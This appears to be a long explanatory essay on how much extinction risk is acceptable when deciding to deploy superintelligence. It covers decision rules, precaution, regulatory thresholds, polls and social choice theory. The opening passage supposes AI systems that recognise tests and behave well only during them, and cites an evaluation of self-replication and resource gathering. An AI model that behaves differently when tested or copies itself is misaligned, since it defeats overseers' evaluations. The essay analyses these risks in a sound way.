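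The possibility of deception limits what even a long series of tests can show. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, safe systems always pass, and each test catches a dangerous system 90% of the time. One pass would lower the probability of danger to 2.4%. But if half of all dangerous systems could recognise every test and behave well, and each test still caught the other half 90% of the time, one pass would lower it only to about 12%. Further passes would never bring it below 11%.

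Even if a system behaves honestly during tests, showing that it very rarely fails takes a very large number of trials. If it completes 1,000 independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about 3 million trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble the situations that matter, and nobody can run a realistic trial in which a system has the chance to take over the world.

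Häggström likens the physicists' conclusion in 1946 to that of OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources without help, and that the risks needed further research. OpenAI released the model anyway. Calling for more research is reasonable, but it does not lower the risk of acting before that research is done.

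### Choosing when the estimates disagree

Economists call uncertainty "ambiguity" when the probabilities themselves are unknown or disputed. For example, three experts might put the risk of pressing the button at 0.1%, 5% and 25%, and you might have no reason to trust one more than another.

You could take the average, about 10%. This is the correct probability if each expert is equally likely to be right, and it is the only number that anyone who follows expected utility needs. But it depends almost entirely on the most worried expert's estimate. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, the cube root of the three figures multiplied together, which is 2.3%. So people who agree on how much to trust each expert can still disagree about how to combine the estimates.

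You could instead act as if the highest credible estimate were true. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler formalized this idea in 1989 to represent people who prefer known odds to unknown ones.

Maximin is an even stricter rule, which uses no probabilities and selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the standard example, everyone may die at once if you press and everyone has 40 years left if you don't, so maximin forbids pressing.

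The table applies these rules to three people whose risk limits come from the earlier calculations. The first values every year equally and accepts a risk of up to 97%. For the second, the value of extra years levels off, which gives a limit of 37%. The third values years as the second does but also cares a great deal about humanity's continuation, and has a limit of 3%.

| Rule | Risk it uses | Limit of 97% | Limit of 37% | Limit of 3% |
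|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10% | Press | Press | Refuse |
| Geometric mean | 2.3% | Press | Press | Press |
| Highest credible estimate | 25% | Press | Press | Refuse |
| Maximin | None | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

Relying on the highest credible estimate gives great power to whoever decides which experts are credible. If a fourth expert put the risk at 99%, all three people would have to refuse. If they used the average instead, it would rise only to 32%, and the person with a limit of 37% would still press.

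Maximin is too crude to be a general rule. It would forbid pressing even if every expert put the risk at one in a trillion and success would end all disease. It also cannot rank the two options if humanity might die out without the technology, since the worst outcome is then the same for both.

In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a limited version of the precautionary principle. Drawing on John Rawls, he argued that maximin, which means choosing the option with the least bad worst case, is reasonable when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and have alternatives that could turn out unacceptably badly. He added that the principle applies only if the possible outcomes are realistic.

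Gardiner's version suits a company deciding whether to delay a new model by a few months. If credible experts cannot agree on the chance of a catastrophe, and the delay would hardly hurt the company's customers, it should wait. The principle is much less helpful in deciding whether to give up superintelligence forever. A contented 30-year-old may care little about living beyond 80, but a man of 85 with a failing heart does not think the cautious option guarantees him enough. The principle can't settle their disagreement, because applying it depends on how much each of them already values the benefits.

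### Can precaution forbid everything?

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a precautionary rule against taking any serious risk would forbid both acting and not acting, because there are risks on all sides. For example, strict testing of new medicines prevents some deaths but causes others by delaying good treatments. Similarly, pressing the button could kill everyone, while refusing could deprive billions of people of centuries of life and leave humanity exposed to other dangers.

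Sunstein is right about the broad rule, but his objection is much weaker against Gardiner's version, because its conditions seldom hold for both options at once. For example, releasing an AI model might threaten an unacceptable disaster, but a short delay rarely does. Sunstein also supports special precautions against catastrophes when nobody can assign them probabilities.

Ord and colleagues argue that their concern about undetected errors doesn't rule out dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that doing so won't destroy the world. They see no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two imaginary risks cancel out. AI is different because researchers can describe how a system with the wrong goals might come to overpower people, even if they disagree about how likely that is.

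The objection is still serious when both options could plausibly end in extinction. If a superintelligence might prevent an engineered pandemic that would otherwise kill everyone, caution alone doesn't favour either choice. People then have to go back to rough estimates of both risks and ask whether waiting, which keeps the choice open, would reduce them.

### Taking the risk again and again

In Häggström's example, where each release carries an independent 2% risk, humanity has about even odds of surviving 34 releases (0.98^34 ≈ 0.503).

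Someone who would accept a total risk of 2% from AI would reach that limit after one release with a 2% risk. To spread the 2% evenly over 34 releases, they could accept only about 0.06% each time. Someone who cares only about expected years of life could accept all 34 releases at 2% each if that were the only way to reach a life of 1,400 years. Their chance of surviving all 34 would be about half, and half of 1,400 is still far more than the 40 years they would otherwise expect.

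However, the risks may not be independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that every model of a certain kind is fatal and a 98% chance that none is. The first release would then show which is true, and the total risk would remain 2% no matter how many followed. AI risk probably falls somewhere between these cases. Surviving many releases is some evidence that similar models are safe, but weaker evidence that a much more capable one is.

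In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Bankman-Fried said he would, if the second Earth really doubled the total value. Cowen then asked whether playing double or nothing again and again would eventually leave nothing. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence.

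His answer follows from valuing every Earth equally and caring only about the average. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02. After ten rounds the average is 1.22 Earths, but the player has a 0.12% chance of 1,024 Earths and a 99.88% chance of none. Another round always raises the average, so a player who follows this rule keeps playing and is practically certain to lose everything.

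Most people would take this as a reason to reject the rule. Someone who values Earths by the square root of their number would refuse the first round, because 0.51 times the square root of 2 is 0.72, less than the 1 they already have. In the button case, even someone who values every year equally has a reason to stop, because a successful launch does not keep doubling everyone's lifespan. Once people can expect to live for 1,400 years, another gamble with the same risk would have to offer far more extra years than the first to be worth taking.

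### Who should have to prove what

When nobody can establish the probability of catastrophe, the decision often depends on who has the burden of proof. If critics must prove that a technology is dangerous, developers may go ahead while the evidence is unclear, but if developers must prove that it is safe, they have to wait.

Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He compares this with criminal trials, where the prosecution bears the burden of proof because convicting an innocent person is such a serious error. With extinction, the worst error is to dismiss a real danger, so the burden of proof falls on people who want to dismiss the danger.

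The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 shows what can happen when the burden of proof falls on those who warn of danger. Engineers at the booster rockets' supplier warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold, and the company at first recommended a delay. NASA officials objected angrily, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. The launch went ahead, and all seven crew members died. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of one in 100,000 per flight, while engineers at the agency thought the true figure was about one in 100. The crews died on two of the shuttle's 135 missions.

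Price suggests the rate of serious accidents on commercial flights, about one in 10 million, as a very rough upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that might wipe out humanity. With 8 billion people alive, even that risk comes to 800 expected deaths. No developer could demonstrate such a low risk with present methods, because the chance of an undetected mistake in the safety argument would be much larger. Insisting on this limit would therefore amount to a ban of unknown length, and people who think that refusing the technology would lead to billions of deaths can reasonably ask for the ban to be justified too.

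The burden of proof should therefore depend on what each side proposes. A developer who wants to release a system now, when a delay would do little harm, should have to show that the risk is acceptable, as Häggström also argues. Someone who wants to ban the technology permanently should have to show that waiting and further safety work could not make it worth having. Neither can meet this burden just by pointing out that nobody has proved them wrong.

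In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent recommended appointing a separate team to search for flaws in the case for safety, because ordinary scientific habits are too relaxed. Researchers routinely dismiss an idea with a 1% chance of being true, but a 1% chance of error is alarming when the error could kill everyone. Kent later added that experts with no stake in an experiment should join the debate, and that society should agree on the acceptable level of risk well in advance. Otherwise the people who want to go ahead can calculate the risk first and then decide that it is low enough.

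## What risks people accept for themselves and for others

Kent wanted society to agree on an acceptable level of risk before an experiment begins. One way to look for such a level is to study the dangers people already live with. People drive, smoke, work in mines and live near chemical plants, and accident records show roughly how many die as a result.

### Voluntary and involuntary risks

In a 1969 article in *Science*, the American engineer Chauncey Starr compared the risk of death from various activities with estimates of their benefits, and sorted the activities by whether people chose them. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, quote his conclusion that the public will accept voluntary risks "roughly 1000 times greater" than involuntary ones. Starr also suggested that the acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight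 times as dangerous and still be acceptable.

Suppose Starr's ratio held for AI and someone would accept a 2% personal risk, the top of Aaronson's range for his Faust parameter. A thousandth of that risk is one in 50,000, which across 8 billion people comes to 160,000 expected deaths.

Otway and Cohen repeated Starr's analysis with the same data and found that it could not support such precise conclusions. Starr's curve for involuntary risks had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so the position of that point was arbitrary. When Otway and Cohen fitted a curve to the other three, risk rose with about the sixth power of the benefit, compared with the 1.8th power for voluntary activities. The two fitted curves cross, so no single ratio separates them.

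The benefits were also hard to estimate. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American, while Otway and Cohen got about $100 by a different method. Under the third-power rule, a tenfold change in the benefit changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 1,000, which is as large as the gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary risks.

Starr's third-power rule came partly from miners' wages, which rose much more slowly than the danger of the work. But miners would earn something even in a safe job. After Otway and Cohen subtracted $2 an hour for this, the remaining pay rose roughly in proportion to the danger. The difference matters for a technology with very large benefits, because ten times the benefit would justify 1,000 times the risk under Starr's rule, but only ten times the risk if acceptable risk is proportional to benefit.

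Otway and Cohen still thought that people care a great deal about whether they can control or avoid a risk. They objected more broadly that accident statistics record what happened to people who may not have known the danger or had a better choice. A smoker may underestimate the harm from cigarettes, and a driver may be unable to afford a safer car.

The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues therefore asked people directly. In the late 1970s they had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants also judged how much safer each would have to become to be acceptable, or how much riskier it could be and still be acceptable. They generally thought the existing risks were too high, which is a serious problem for Starr's method because it assumes that society has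 accepted the risks it lives with. Their ratings of existing risk bore little relation to their ratings of benefit, but they called higher risks acceptable for activities and technologies they rated as more beneficial.

The study's participants were 76 members of one organisation, so they can't represent the public. They rated each risk on nine characteristics, including whether people take it voluntarily, whether it is new, whether people dread it and whether it can kill many people at once. Many of these characteristics were correlated, which helps explain why the effect of choice is hard to isolate. People who live near a nuclear plant, for example, did not choose its risks, but nuclear power is also unfamiliar and could cause a major disaster. Superintelligence has these characteristics too, so someone who objects to its risks may be reacting to its novelty or scale as much as to the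 lack of choice.

### Choosing for someone else

The person at the button chooses for other people as well as for themselves. Psychologists and economists have studied a simpler version of this decision by asking participants to choose between a safe and a risky option, either for themselves or for someone else.

Polman and Wu (2020), in *Decision Making for Others Involving Risk*, combined 128 results from 71 papers. On average, people took slightly more risk for others than for themselves. The difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation. If you picked at random one choice made for another person and one made for oneself, the choice for another person would be riskier only about 53% of the time.

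People seem to be more cautious for others than for themselves when physical safety is at stake. In *I Can Take the Risk, But You Should Be Safe*, Stone and colleagues (2013) asked participants to make decisions for themselves or for a friend. Participants were more cautious for the friend when there was physical danger, but bolder for the friend in romantic situations. The researchers argued that people choosing for others follow what society approves of, which is caution about injuries and boldness in love.

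Doctors show a similar pattern. Ubel, Angott and Zikmund-Fisher (2011), in *Physicians Recommend Different Treatments for Patients Than They Would Choose for Themselves*, described two operations for colon cancer to 242 American doctors. One had a higher death rate but avoided some unpleasant lasting complications. Among doctors who imagined having the cancer themselves, 38% chose the deadlier operation, but about 25% of those advising a patient recommended it. The more cautious advice wasn't necessarily better for patients, who might have disliked the complications as much as the doctors did.

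These experiments give some reason to think that people would choose differently for humanity than for themselves, but they don't show how differently. Participants usually decided for only one other person, and the choice was often hypothetical. They also seldom shared the outcome, whereas the person who presses the button would either enjoy the same long life as everyone else or die with them.

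### How regulators draw limits

Regulators have to set limits whether or not psychologists agree on what people want. The British Health and Safety Executive developed a system with three bands of risk. For nuclear power, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year from a single plant, and broadly acceptable below one in a million, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) report in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Between those limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Critics find the standard vague and think it can hold back innovation.

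HSE's 2001 guidance, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, set the upper limit on a worker's risk of death at about one in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit for the public. British practice therefore also allows greater risk for people who have some choice about facing it, but the ratio is far below Starr's 1,000.

If a technology might kill everyone, each person's risk of dying from it equals the probability of extinction. The British limit for the public would then forbid an AI system with a yearly extinction risk above 0.01%. Over a century, a risk at that limit would add up to about 1%. Jones's illustrative risk of 1% a year is 100 times higher, yet in his model a person with logarithmic utility would accept it for 40 years.

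Even at 0.01%, the expected toll is 800,000 deaths a year. The duty to reduce risk would also continue below the limit. If more safety work could lower a system's extinction risk from 0.005% to 0.004%, it would save 80,000 lives on average. Even if a life is worth only $1 million, the developer should spend at least $80 billion on the work, and considerably more before the cost became grossly disproportionate. But if the work delayed a technology that would otherwise end nearly all ordinary deaths, about as many people would die in half a day's delay as the work saved. Deaths from delay also count against a safety measure under the British standard, so applying it still requires judging whether waiting is safe.

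Limits on individual risk were designed for hazards that kill a few people at a time. Many regulators add a separate limit for accidents that kill large numbers at once, and some lower the permitted probability faster than the number of deaths rises. Koessler and colleagues give the example of the Dutch nuclear industry, where the highest permitted yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people is 1 in 100,000, divided by N².

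| Deaths in one accident | Highest yearly probability | Average deaths a year at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 0.00001 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 0.000001 |

An accident that would kill ten times as many people must be 100 times less likely. A regulator who wanted only to limit the average number of deaths would require it to be ten times less likely. The extra strictness reflects an aversion to disasters, much like the view that extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths.

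For an event that would kill 8 billion people, the Dutch formula gives a limit of about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year. No safety argument could establish a risk that low, so the formula, which was devised with reactors in mind, would ban any technology that could plausibly kill everyone, however great its benefits.

Regulators also disagree widely about the acceptable risk of large accidents. In a survey of standards cited by Koessler and colleagues, the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion, a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels.

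Regulators agree more on a limit of one in a million a year for the risk to an individual, but this is weak evidence of what people accept, since most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Econlib traces the figure to the US Food and Drug Administration, which wanted a number that was practically zero. It also points out that each of us has roughly a one in a million chance of dying in any hour.

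Another difficulty with borrowing risk limits from other industries is that those industries offer smaller benefits than superintelligence might. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should consider benefits when they set a limit. Maritime regulators did this by calculating aviation's benefit per expected death, using airlines' revenue to measure the benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, since a company might earn very little of a major scientific discovery's value to everyone else.

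### Risk thresholds for AI

Koessler and colleagues propose that AI developers adopt limits of this kind, called risk thresholds, which set a maximum probability for a given harm. For example, a company might decide not to release a model if doing so would raise the chance of terrorists acquiring a biological weapon by more than 0.01 percentage points.

When the paper appeared in 2024, leading AI companies were using capability thresholds instead. Under these, a company adds safeguards once a model can do certain things, such as help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Capabilities are easier to measure than risks, but they are an imperfect guide to danger, because the same capability could be fairly harmless in a well-guarded model and disastrous in one that anybody can copy.

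Koessler and colleagues recommend using both. The company, or preferably a regulator, would first decide how much risk is acceptable. Analysts would then trace how a capability could lead to harm, estimate the point at which the risk would exceed the limit, and identify safeguards that could bring it back down. After that, developers would mostly test for capabilities. Direct estimates of risk would inform decisions but not settle them, because they are still too unreliable.

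Setting a limit in advance, as Kent recommended, doesn't stop a company from adjusting its risk estimate to meet it. If the limit is 1% and the company's first estimate is 2%, it has a strong reason to look for a lower one. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates and that different assessors judge separate steps, such as obtaining a pathogen and releasing it. No single assessor could then easily choose a number that brought the total below the limit.

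The total risk allowed also depends on whether a limit covers each danger separately or several together. American rules for rocket launches once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gases and blast, but regulators later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. If an AI company allowed a 0.01% risk of extinction from each of ten dangers, the total risk could reach about 0.1%.

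Competition creates another loophole. For existing dangers such as cyberattacks, it usually makes sense to measure only the risk that a new model adds. But if every company assumes that its rivals will soon release something equally dangerous, each can claim that its own model adds almost no risk. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies might then act recklessly partly because they expect others to.

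Koessler and colleagues do not say what risk of extinction from AI would be acceptable. They think that society needs to discuss this question, and that if it delays, companies will answer the question implicitly whenever they release a model.

### What pollsters have asked about AI

Pollsters usually ask how likely people think a catastrophe is, how worried they are, or whether development should slow down. They seem to ask very rarely what probability of catastrophe people would accept, or whether development should proceed at a stated probability. There is therefore little direct evidence for or against Häggström's guess that most people would refuse even a 1% risk.

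The nearest substitutes are questions about policy. In September 2026 the research firm Public First asked 2,064 American adults about AI for Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48% wanted to pause development, 31% wanted it to continue, and the rest did not know. Public First also asked people in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. According to the Ukrainian news report *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), support across all six countries ranged from 45% to 51% for a pause and from 31% to 40% for continuing.

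When the poll also asked Americans to choose between safety and national leadership, 43% said they would accept the United States falling behind other countries to make AI safer, and 37% said they would take risks to keep it ahead, according to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

These answers show that many people want more caution, but not how much risk anyone would accept. One person might want a pause because she thinks the risk is 1% and would accept only 0.1%, while another might want one because he thinks the risk is 20% and would accept 10%. The pause option also described AI as already advanced enough, so someone who was content with today's products could choose it without fearing a catastrophe.

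A choice between pausing and continuing AI development also leaves out slowing it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) summarises its poll as finding that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

Asking people how likely a catastrophe is doesn't show whether they would accept the risk. In the Politico poll, 17% of Americans said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These groups add up to 63%, but only 48% supported a pause, so at least 15% saw a moderate or greater risk and did not choose a pause. Some of them may have been undecided, and others may have thought the benefits worth the danger or doubted that a pause would work.

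People can worry about a risk and still accept it, as some do when they board a flight. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. People can also support rules without caring much about them. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) cites research in which the public broadly favoured strong AI regulation but ranked it low among political issues.

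### Why the answers are hard to use

The form of a question can greatly change how concerned people appear. Mandel (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, cites a survey of 912 college graduates who put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 2%. In the 2026 poll, most Americans saw at least a moderate risk. The surveys reached different people in different years, but their answers may be closer than they look, because someone could reasonably call a 2% chance of extinction a moderate or even a significant risk. The poll's verbal answers therefore can't be converted into percentages.

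Percentage estimates of risk can be hard to compare across surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a median estimate in the 40% to 60% range for the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment. In 2023 the median answer from AI researchers to a similar question was 5%. People who attend a public event on AI risk are probably more worried than most, but the questions also differed. The Harvard survey asked about "unimpeded" AI development and offered ranges of probability, while the researchers could write any number.

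Respondents may also imagine different technologies. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (2025) describes a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 61% of whom thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Many respondents were evidently not thinking of the superintelligence in the button case. They could still consistently expect AI to destroy humanity, since a machine could be dangerous without being smarter than people.

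Very small probabilities are especially hard to judge. According to *Risk within reason*, people have great trouble distinguishing a risk of one in 10 million from one of one in 100,000. For the button, that difference is about 79,000 expected deaths. A respondent who calls a risk of one in a million acceptable may mean only "practically none", as the Food and Drug Administration did.

In a better survey, researchers could randomly divide respondents into three groups and tell each group a different risk: 0.01%, 1% or 10%. They would describe the same benefits to every group and offer waiting as an option. They could also ask separately about a risk to the respondent alone and a risk to everyone. If just as many people accepted the 1% risk as the 0.01% risk, researchers would know not to treat the answers as real limits on the risk people will accept.

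Such a survey could test a developer's claim that most people would gladly take the gamble, or a critic's claim that hardly anyone would. It could not show that the majority was right, because people may misunderstand the danger or think too little about the others it would affect. Even if 70% of respondents accepted a 1% risk after careful thought, the other 30% would face it too.

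## Turning many people's risk attitudes into one choice

A launch that might kill everyone exposes people who would refuse the risk as well as people who would accept it. Anyone deciding on behalf of them all therefore has to combine their attitudes into a single yes or no.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how a planner must combine many people's risk attitudes into one choice, given some modest-looking assumptions. *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2018) lists them. Each person's choices among gambles follow expected utility, and so do the planner's. Everyone uses the same probabilities. The planner also respects unanimity. If everyone is indifferent between two options, so is the planner, and if some people prefer the first and nobody prefers the second, the planner prefers the first.

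Harsanyi showed that the planner must then rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + b

Each U is one person's utility, each a is a positive weight, and b is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking.

To apply this to the button case, give death a value of 0 and a successful launch a value of 1 for everyone. A person whose acceptable risk is q has no preference between pressing and not pressing at that risk, so they must value life without the technology at 1 − q. The planner adds up everyone's weighted values, and so should press when p is below the weighted average of people's acceptable risks. If all the weights are equal, this is the plain average.

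The theorem doesn't determine the weights, which can greatly change the joint limit. Suppose one person accepts a risk of up to 97% and another accepts up to 3%. On the scale above, equal weights give a joint limit of 50%. If we instead give everyone's life without the technology a value of 1, success is worth about 33 to the first person and 1.03 to the second, and the same calculation gives a joint limit of 94%. Both scales describe the two people's choices perfectly and differ only in how much one person's gain counts against the other's loss.

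Harsanyi thought his theorem supported utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total or average well-being. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem describe how people choose among gambles and may not measure how well off they are. For example, someone might prefer $500 to an even chance of $1,000 or nothing because she is cautious, even if the second $500 would do her as much good as the first. Mongin and Pivato think some critics take this objection too far, because it shows only that the utilities might not measure well-being, and further assumptions could still connect the two.

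### Unanimity, majority and the average

In an invented population, 40% of people accept no risk, 35% accept a risk of up to 1%, and 25% accept up to 10%. Everyone agrees that the button carries a 5% risk.

| Rule | Highest risk the group accepts | Decision at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 0% | Refuse |
| Majority | 1% | Refuse |
| Average, with equal weights | 2.85% | Refuse |

All three rules reject the 5% risk, which only a quarter of the population would accept. For the average to reach 5%, each person in that quarter would have to count about 2.7 times as much as anyone else.

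The rules give different results at lower risks. At 2%, averaging leads to pressing even though 75% of people are against it. At 0.5%, a majority favours pressing and averaging gives the same result, but the 40% who accept no risk still block it under unanimity.

An average reflects how much risk each person would accept, while a majority vote counts only whether each person would accept this particular risk. That makes the average more informative but also easier to manipulate. If the bold quarter claimed they would accept a 20% risk, the average would rise to 5.35% and the group would press. People who already accept no risk could not offset this by naming a lower number.

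A unanimity rule is hard to manipulate in this way, but with 8 billion people it would almost certainly forbid pressing the button, however small the risk. It also favours whatever happens by default when people disagree. If withholding the technology required unanimity instead, a single dying patient could force a launch.

### When people disagree about the danger

So far everyone has agreed on the probability, as Harsanyi assumed. Now suppose Amina accepts a risk of up to 1% and thinks the risk is 0.5%, while Ben accepts up to 30% and thinks it is 20%. Both want to launch. But a planner has good evidence that Ben's estimate is right, and Amina would refuse if she knew this. With equal weights, their joint limit is 15.5%, so the planner should refuse a 20% risk even though both people favour the launch.

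Mongin called this "spurious unanimity", because people agree on the action only because their disagreements about facts and values happen to cancel out. He also proved that the problem is general. Suppose two people with different values both maximize expected utility, and sometimes agree about which of two options is better. A planner who also maximizes expected utility can always respect their unanimous preferences only if the two assign exactly the same probabilities.

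Giving up expected utility usually doesn't remove the conflict. Mongin and Pivato explain that it remains even if we ask much less of the planner, namely to prefer an option that would turn out better in every possible circumstance. Many alternatives to expected utility include that requirement, and it is hard to give up.

Another proposal, by the economists Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler, is to defer to unanimous preferences only when people agree on the relevant probabilities. The planner would then separately average people's values and their probabilities. This handles Amina and Ben's case sensibly, but averaging probabilities can throw away evidence.

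Averaging experts' probability estimates can badly understate a risk, as an example from Mongin and Pivato, adapted here to AI, shows. Suppose a system works in one of three ways. The first and third each have a 49% probability and are harmless, while the second has a 2% probability and is fatal. One safety team discovers that the system doesn't work in the third way, and another discovers that it doesn't work in the first. Each team now puts the chance of disaster at about 4%, so the average is also about 4%. But the two discoveries together leave only the second way, so the system is certain to be fatal. Developers should therefore ask experts to share their evidence before averaging their estimates.

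### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

In expected utility theory, caution can come only from how people value outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks people can also reasonably care more about what happens if things go badly. In her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, a chooser starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an 80% chance of an improvement counts as only 64%.

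Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, uses the example of someone thinking of leaving a dull job worth 4 for a start-up. The new job has a 20% chance of being worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. The average is 4.01, slightly better than staying. With r(p) = p², the start-up is worth

1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 ≈ 3.10

so the person should stay. Someone with the opposite attitude, represented by the square root of p, would value the start-up at 4.88.

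In the button case, death is the worst outcome and has a value of 0. With r(p) = p², pressing is better when

(1 − p)² × value of success > value of no deployment

For someone who values every year equally, this becomes (1 − p)² × 1,400 > 40, and the acceptable risk falls from 97% to 83%. If the value of extra years levels off, as in the earlier illustration, the acceptable risk falls from 37% to about 20%. An already low limit of 3% roughly halves, to 1.5%.

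A person who values a life by the square root of its length has the same 83% limit, but because they find the later centuries less valuable. Someone who follows Buchak's theory may value the 1,000th year as much as the coming year and still dislike betting on it.

Buchak distinguishes consistent attitudes to risk from reasonable ones. A person who never leaves home because a car might hit her may be consistent, but most of us would think she worries too much about the worst case. Similarly, someone who values every year equally but accepts no more than a 1% risk in the button case must treat a 99% chance of the longer life as worth only a thirty-fifth of its full value. That much caution seems unreasonable, so a person with a 1% limit probably has other reasons, such as concern for later generations.

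### Choosing for people you don't know

Buchak applies her theory to choices made for other people. Suppose an acquaintance has hurt his shoulder, and the injury is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and relieve a pulled muscle slightly. You might reasonably choose heat for yourself, but Buchak thinks you should give him ice unless you know he would take the risk.

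She concludes that we should follow a person's attitude to risk when we know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. If most people would choose heat but a sizable minority would not, the majority's preference isn't enough to justify choosing it for someone whose attitude we don't know. She contrasts this with buying ice cream for someone whose taste you don't know, where it makes sense to pick the more popular flavour because no flavour is the safe default.

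Buchak's view gives little support to a developer who justifies a risk by saying that most people would accept it. But the view is less restrictive than it may appear, because its cautious default applies only to attitudes to risk, not to how much people value outcomes. Replacing ordinary expected utility with r(p) = p² lowers the limit from 97% to 83%, while assuming that the value of extra years levels off lowers it to 37%. How much people value a very long life therefore matters more here than their dislike of gambling.

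It also matters why 40% of the invented population accept no risk. If they simply can't bear to gamble, Buchak might regard their attitude as unreasonable, and the most cautious remaining limit would be 1%. If they refuse because they care about humanity's continuation, they are expressing a value that a developer can't dismiss as excessive fear.

Buchak also uses the cautious default to argue about fairness. Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls both asked what people would choose if they didn't know which position in society they would occupy. Harsanyi gave each position an equal chance and concluded that society should maximise average well-being. Rawls rejected those probabilities and gave priority to the worst off. Buchak keeps Harsanyi's equal chances but assumes the cautious attitude, and concludes that the interests of worse-off people should count for more, though other people's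 interests still count.

### When deferring to everyone makes things worse

The philosopher Simon Blessenohl has argued that, even if we know everyone's attitude to risk, trying to respect people by following those attitudes sometimes forces us to choose between an option everyone likes less and one that is sure to turn out worse.

For example, suppose Amina now weights probabilities by r(p) = p², while Ben judges plans by their average outcome. A fair coin decides what they each get under either of two plans.

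| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1: Amina | 4 | 4 |
| Plan 1: Ben | 10 | 0 |
| Plan 2: Amina | 10.1 | 0.1 |
| Plan 2: Ben | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Amina prefers the certain 4 in Plan 1 to the gamble in Plan 2, which she values at 2.6. Ben prefers the gamble in Plan 1, which averages 5, to the certain 4.1 in Plan 2. So both prefer Plan 1. But if the coin lands heads, Plan 1 leaves one person with 10 and the other with 4, while Plan 2 leaves one with 10.1 and the other with 4.1. If it lands tails, Plan 2 is again slightly better. A planner who doesn't mind who gets which amount knows in advance that Plan 1 will turn out worse.

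*Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each* (2022) proposes solving this problem by considering the complaints individuals could make about a choice. Amina has an obvious complaint about Plan 2, since it would make her gamble, against her wishes, for a gain of a tenth of a point for each position. That seems a good reason to choose Plan 1, but accepting it requires the planner to care about more than the final amounts.

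No such swap is possible with the button, because everyone lives or dies together. Blessenohl's dilemma is more relevant to deciding who should take part in a risky trial or get a new treatment first. In those cases, giving the risks to people who want them might seem worse in theory than it is.

Hayashi (2020), in *Can we have a sensible definition of collective risk aversion?*, found a related difficulty. He required society to become more cautious when its members do, and to prefer one gamble to another when they all do. Together these natural conditions have the unwelcome implication that, among populations whose members differ in their caution but rank riskless outcomes in the same way, society's attitude to risk must always match that of one particular individual.

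Hayashi's result concerns a rule for ranking all gambles. For one yes-or-no choice with an agreed probability, the average limit meets both of his conditions, because it falls when people become more cautious and never goes against a unanimous preference.

### Can caution favour extinction?

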